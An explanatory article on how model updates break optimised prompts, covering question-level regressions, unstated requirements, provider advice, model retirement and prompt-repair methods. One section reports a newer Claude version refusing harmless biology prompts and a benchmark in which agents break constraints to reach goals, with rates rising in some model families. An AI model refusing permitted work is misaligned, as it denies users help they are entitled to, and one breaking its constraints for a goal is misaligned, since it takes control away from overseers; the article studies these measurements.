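Research that keeps one prompt fixed goes back to Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the average scores of two dated snapshots on several tasks. Later work looks at individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test corrected for the number of questions.

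| Update | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
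| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Some questions got reliably worse in every row, even where the average rose. When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels at random 1,000 times, they almost never found a reliable change using the same procedure, so chance can't explain these results. The researchers deliberately chose tests on which the models were neither nearly always right nor nearly always wrong, so the shares would be lower on an easy task.

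The drop in instruction-following from GPT-5.5 to Sol came almost entirely from small formatting differences. It shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04 under a looser scoring rule that ignores them. These differences are real failures for a program that needs an exact format, but a clearer format instruction might fix them without a prompt search.

A model update is more likely to break a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task. In 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The researchers then compared three snapshots of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3 70B.

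Performance on a requirement got worse in 22.9% of cases, but that includes drops of one or two points, which could be chance with about 100 test examples per task. Large drops are better evidence. Requirements the prompt didn't state lost more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot was 48% less likely to produce them than its May snapshot.

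This matters for optimised prompts because a search is unlikely to add an instruction for something the target model already does. If the pool's old model always gave prices in the local currency, the search would probably never add a rule to do so, and a new model could start converting them to another currency.

Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study of toxicity detection in which 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong across updates. Yu and colleagues found that the rate depends heavily on the size of the update. With UMBRELA, 28.0% of ratings went from right to wrong between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, but only 2.3% did between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

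It would help to know in advance which answers an update is likely to spoil. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The simplest signal is the new model's confidence in its own answer. Another is

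(1/T) · [ log π_new(y) − log π_old(y) ]

where y is the new model's answer, T is its length in tokens, and π is the probability that each model gives to it. A high value means that the old model would have been much less likely to write this answer.

Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Comparisons between the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best on every task. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old model. This requires access to both models' token probabilities, which many providers don't offer, and it stops working once the provider retires the old model.

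### Refusals and misconduct after an update

An update can change a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran the same 141 biology research prompts five times on each of three versions of Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 kept all the earlier refusals and also refused 23 prompts that the earlier versions had answered. Twenty-one of these were harmless and two were borderline, so the stricter behaviour did not improve detection of harmful requests.

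*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, which test whether an agent breaks its constraints to reach a goal. The rate of misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. The clearest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that newer GPT and Claude models refused a fixed set of harmful prompts less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more often.

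Al Hasan and Biswas found more stability within model families and suggest that one snapshot is reasonably representative of its family. For instance, refusals of harmless prompts about demographic groups rose by only two percentage points from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Their suggestion may hold for a broad comparison of developers, but the Opus and Grok results make it a risky assumption for a particular product.

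None of these studies used an optimised safety prompt, but they suggest how one could fail after a model update. Suppose a search added strong warnings because the old model answered too many harmful requests. If the new model is already stricter, the same warnings could make it refuse harmless questions, such as how to clean a hot tub.

### What providers recommend

OpenAI advises developers to write prompts for GPT-5.5 from scratch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. It recommends starting with the smallest prompt that does the job, which still includes the goal, the criteria for success and any firm limits, and then adjusting it using representative examples. OpenAI says older prompts often prescribe every step because older models needed it, but with GPT-5.5 the extra detail adds noise or makes answers sound mechanical.

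Lance Martin, a technical specialist at Anthropic, gave similar advice in a talk that Huxiu published in Chinese as *Anthropic 工程师：别再用老办法写提示词了，它正在拖累你的Claude* (2026). Martin recommends deleting instructions such as "think step by step" and "check your work carefully", which make newer Claude models use more tokens and sometimes perform worse. He adds that contradictory rules confuse newer models, which try to follow both, whereas older models tended to ignore one.

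Martin's evidence is a demonstration with about 50 invented customer-support tickets. Moving from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 lowered cost and slightly improved performance, even with outdated instructions in the prompt. Removing those instructions improved both further. But Martin had added them on purpose, so the demonstration can't show how common outdated instructions are in real prompts or how much harm they do there.

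Prompting advice also changes between model generations. OpenAI warned that GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred fewer unstated rules, so prompts needed to be more explicit. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect on Tursio, a company whose software turns questions into database queries. Its old prompts passed 100% of the company's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5 preview. The newer models sometimes left out the sorting implied by a phrase like "last three months", or mistook a column called TIMES_LATE for a date. Rewritten prompts, which grew from a few lines to about a page, restored the pass rate on GPT-4.1 to 100%.

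Both 100% figures partly reflect selection, because the developers adjusted the prompts until those tests passed. Any other model would probably have failed a few of the tests with the old prompts.

The measurements support part of the providers' advice. In Davari and colleagues' experiment, starting afresh was the better choice if the developer was going to run an ordinary search on the new model. Without a new search, starting afresh would have lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about what to delete. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told, so many instructions are redundant at any given moment. But a requirement that is safe to leave out today is more likely to fail at the next update. It seems sensible to delete instructions about how to think and keep the ones about what the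 answer must or must not contain.

### When the old model retires

Developers often leave themselves no time for such tests. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 5,139 code changes in open-source projects that appeared to replace a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. For models already shut down, an estimated 82% of genuine replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Some applications were no longer in active use, so not every late change meant a broken product. But some failures went unnoticed. For example, an app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

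Longer notice was associated with earlier action. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% of replacements were late, compared with about 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Replacing that service required developers to rewrite their code instead of just changing a model name, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

Developers mentioned a new prompt in their messages for only 8% of the changes, and a set of evaluation tests for 4.5%. They don't record everything they do in such messages, so the true shares are probably higher. Even so, most of these projects seem to have used their old prompt with a new model without measuring the result.

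Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a more careful model replacement in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Their company's question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and relied on Claude 3 Haiku, which was due to be retired soon. They ran the existing prompt on candidate replacement models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, estimated correctness rose by 12.8 points on the company's own questions and 8.2 points on HotpotQA.

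The judge model was lenient. On the company's questions, it marked about 91% of the right answers and 38% of the wrong ones as correct, so a one-point rise in true correctness would raise the judged score by only 0.91 − 0.38 = 0.53 points. The researchers estimated these rates from a sample graded by people and corrected the scores accordingly, which widened the uncertainty but made the comparison much more trustworthy.

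They then tried to improve the prompt for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, one of the two models they chose. Manual rewriting, Amazon's own prompt optimiser and MIPROv2 all failed to produce a clearly better one. One MIPROv2 prompt raised estimated correctness on the company's questions by 8.0 points, but it also raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 2.1% to 7.5% and didn't improve results on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt carried over surprisingly well. But they didn't test a plain prompt, so the new models may have been good enough to do well with almost any sensible instructions.

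### Repairing a prompt after an update

A reasonable procedure, based on these studies, is:

1. Tie the system to a fixed snapshot and note its retirement date. Before then, run the old model several times on every validation question and safety check, and save the answers.
2. Run the old prompt, the seed prompt and a minimal prompt on the new snapshot. The minimal prompt should contain only the goal, the firm requirements and the output format.
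3. Choose the shortest prompt that does about as well as the best. If it is good enough, skip the search.
4. Otherwise, search again from the old prompt, with protection for instructions that still work. If the budget allows, run a second search from the minimal prompt.
5. Check the result on harmful and harmless requests and on every requirement that the search didn't score.
6. Compare the final prompt with the seed prompt on untouched test questions, and keep the previous prompt in case of problems.

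Testing three prompts five times each on 100 questions takes 1,500 calls. Davari and colleagues' searches on GPT-4o took about 2,800 to 10,000 calls per task, so it makes sense to run the smaller test first to see whether a search is necessary. Repeated runs matter because single answers are unreliable. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of small open models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed.

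The comparison also has to keep everything else the same. Kim found that some replacement models reject old settings for temperature or maximum output length, and a new output limit can cut answers short. If the judge model changes too, the new judge should grade the saved answers again. Otherwise a change in the judge could look like a change in the target model. UMBRELA's ratings, for example, shifted substantially between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini.

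TRAS is one way to protect useful instructions during a new search. In each round, the optimiser model criticises the prompt's errors, as in other reflective methods. It also reads the successful answers, works out which parts of the prompt probably helped, and writes directions to keep or strengthen them. TRAS repeats both steps, has a model summarise the results, and edits the prompt using the summaries. Starting from the old prompts on GPT-4o, the average scores over the five tasks were:

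| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Old prompt, unchanged | 76.1% |
| PromptAgent | 79.2% |
| PromptAgent with repeated, summarised criticism | 81.9% |
| PromptAgent with directions to preserve what works | 84.6% |
| TRAS (both additions) | 86.9% |

TRAS beat both the unchanged prompt and PromptAgent on every task, and preserving what works seems to have contributed more than the repetition. These results show that an optimiser should protect good instructions. But Davari and colleagues didn't run TRAS from the default prompts on GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether the old prompt is the best place to start.

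Amazon researchers protect part of the prompt more strictly. Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, divide a prompt into its meaning, its output structure and the conventions of a particular model. They freeze the meaning, such as the definition of each product attribute to extract, and search over the other two parts for the prompt P that maximises

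J(M, P) − λ · Risk(M, P)

where M is the new model, J is its F1 score on the task, and Risk rises with format errors, policy violations and unstable answers. The constant λ sets how much the risk counts. The program rejects any prompt that fails a hard check on format or policy. If the winner fails on validation data, it goes back to the last prompt that worked.

On a large set of product data, this raised Nova Lite's F1 score from 75.1% with a standard prompt to 76.5%, close to an expert's 76.6%, with 97% less manual work. The gain is small, and the method can't help if the new model misunderstands the frozen part. It suits a format problem like GPT-5.6 Sol's better than one like Tursio's misread column names.

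Tursio's developers instead rewrote only the prompts that failed. They built a set of 110 questions at three levels of difficulty, fixed the failing prompts with the help of OpenAI's guide, and repeated this until every question passed. Then they ran their older regression tests and added questions to the set wherever those tests exposed a gap. Their first migration took a couple of months, and this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Some of the 110 questions should be kept out of the rewriting, so that the final score shows how the prompts handle questions they were not tuned on.

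Writing every known requirement into the prompt is not a good safeguard. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell by up to 19% as prompts stated more requirements, because the models struggled to follow them all. Optimisers that received feedback on each requirement beat the baselines by an average of 4.8%, and one of them also shortened the prompts by 43% by omitting requirements the model already met. After an update, a developer would have to check that the model still meets the omitted requirements.

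For the safety check, *Enmo Safety* (2026) proposes accepting a revision only if neither unsafe behaviour nor refusals of harmless requests increase. Two revisions met this rule in seven rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5. One cut refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7% without increasing unsafe behaviour, and the other cut unsafe behaviour from 1.1% to zero. These figures probably overstate the gains because they come from the same data used to decide which revisions to accept.

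The rule also wrongly rejected a good revision. A technical error had removed one answer from the new results, so one unsafe answer out of 89 counted as worse than one out of 90. The researchers fixed this by comparing only requests scored under both prompts.
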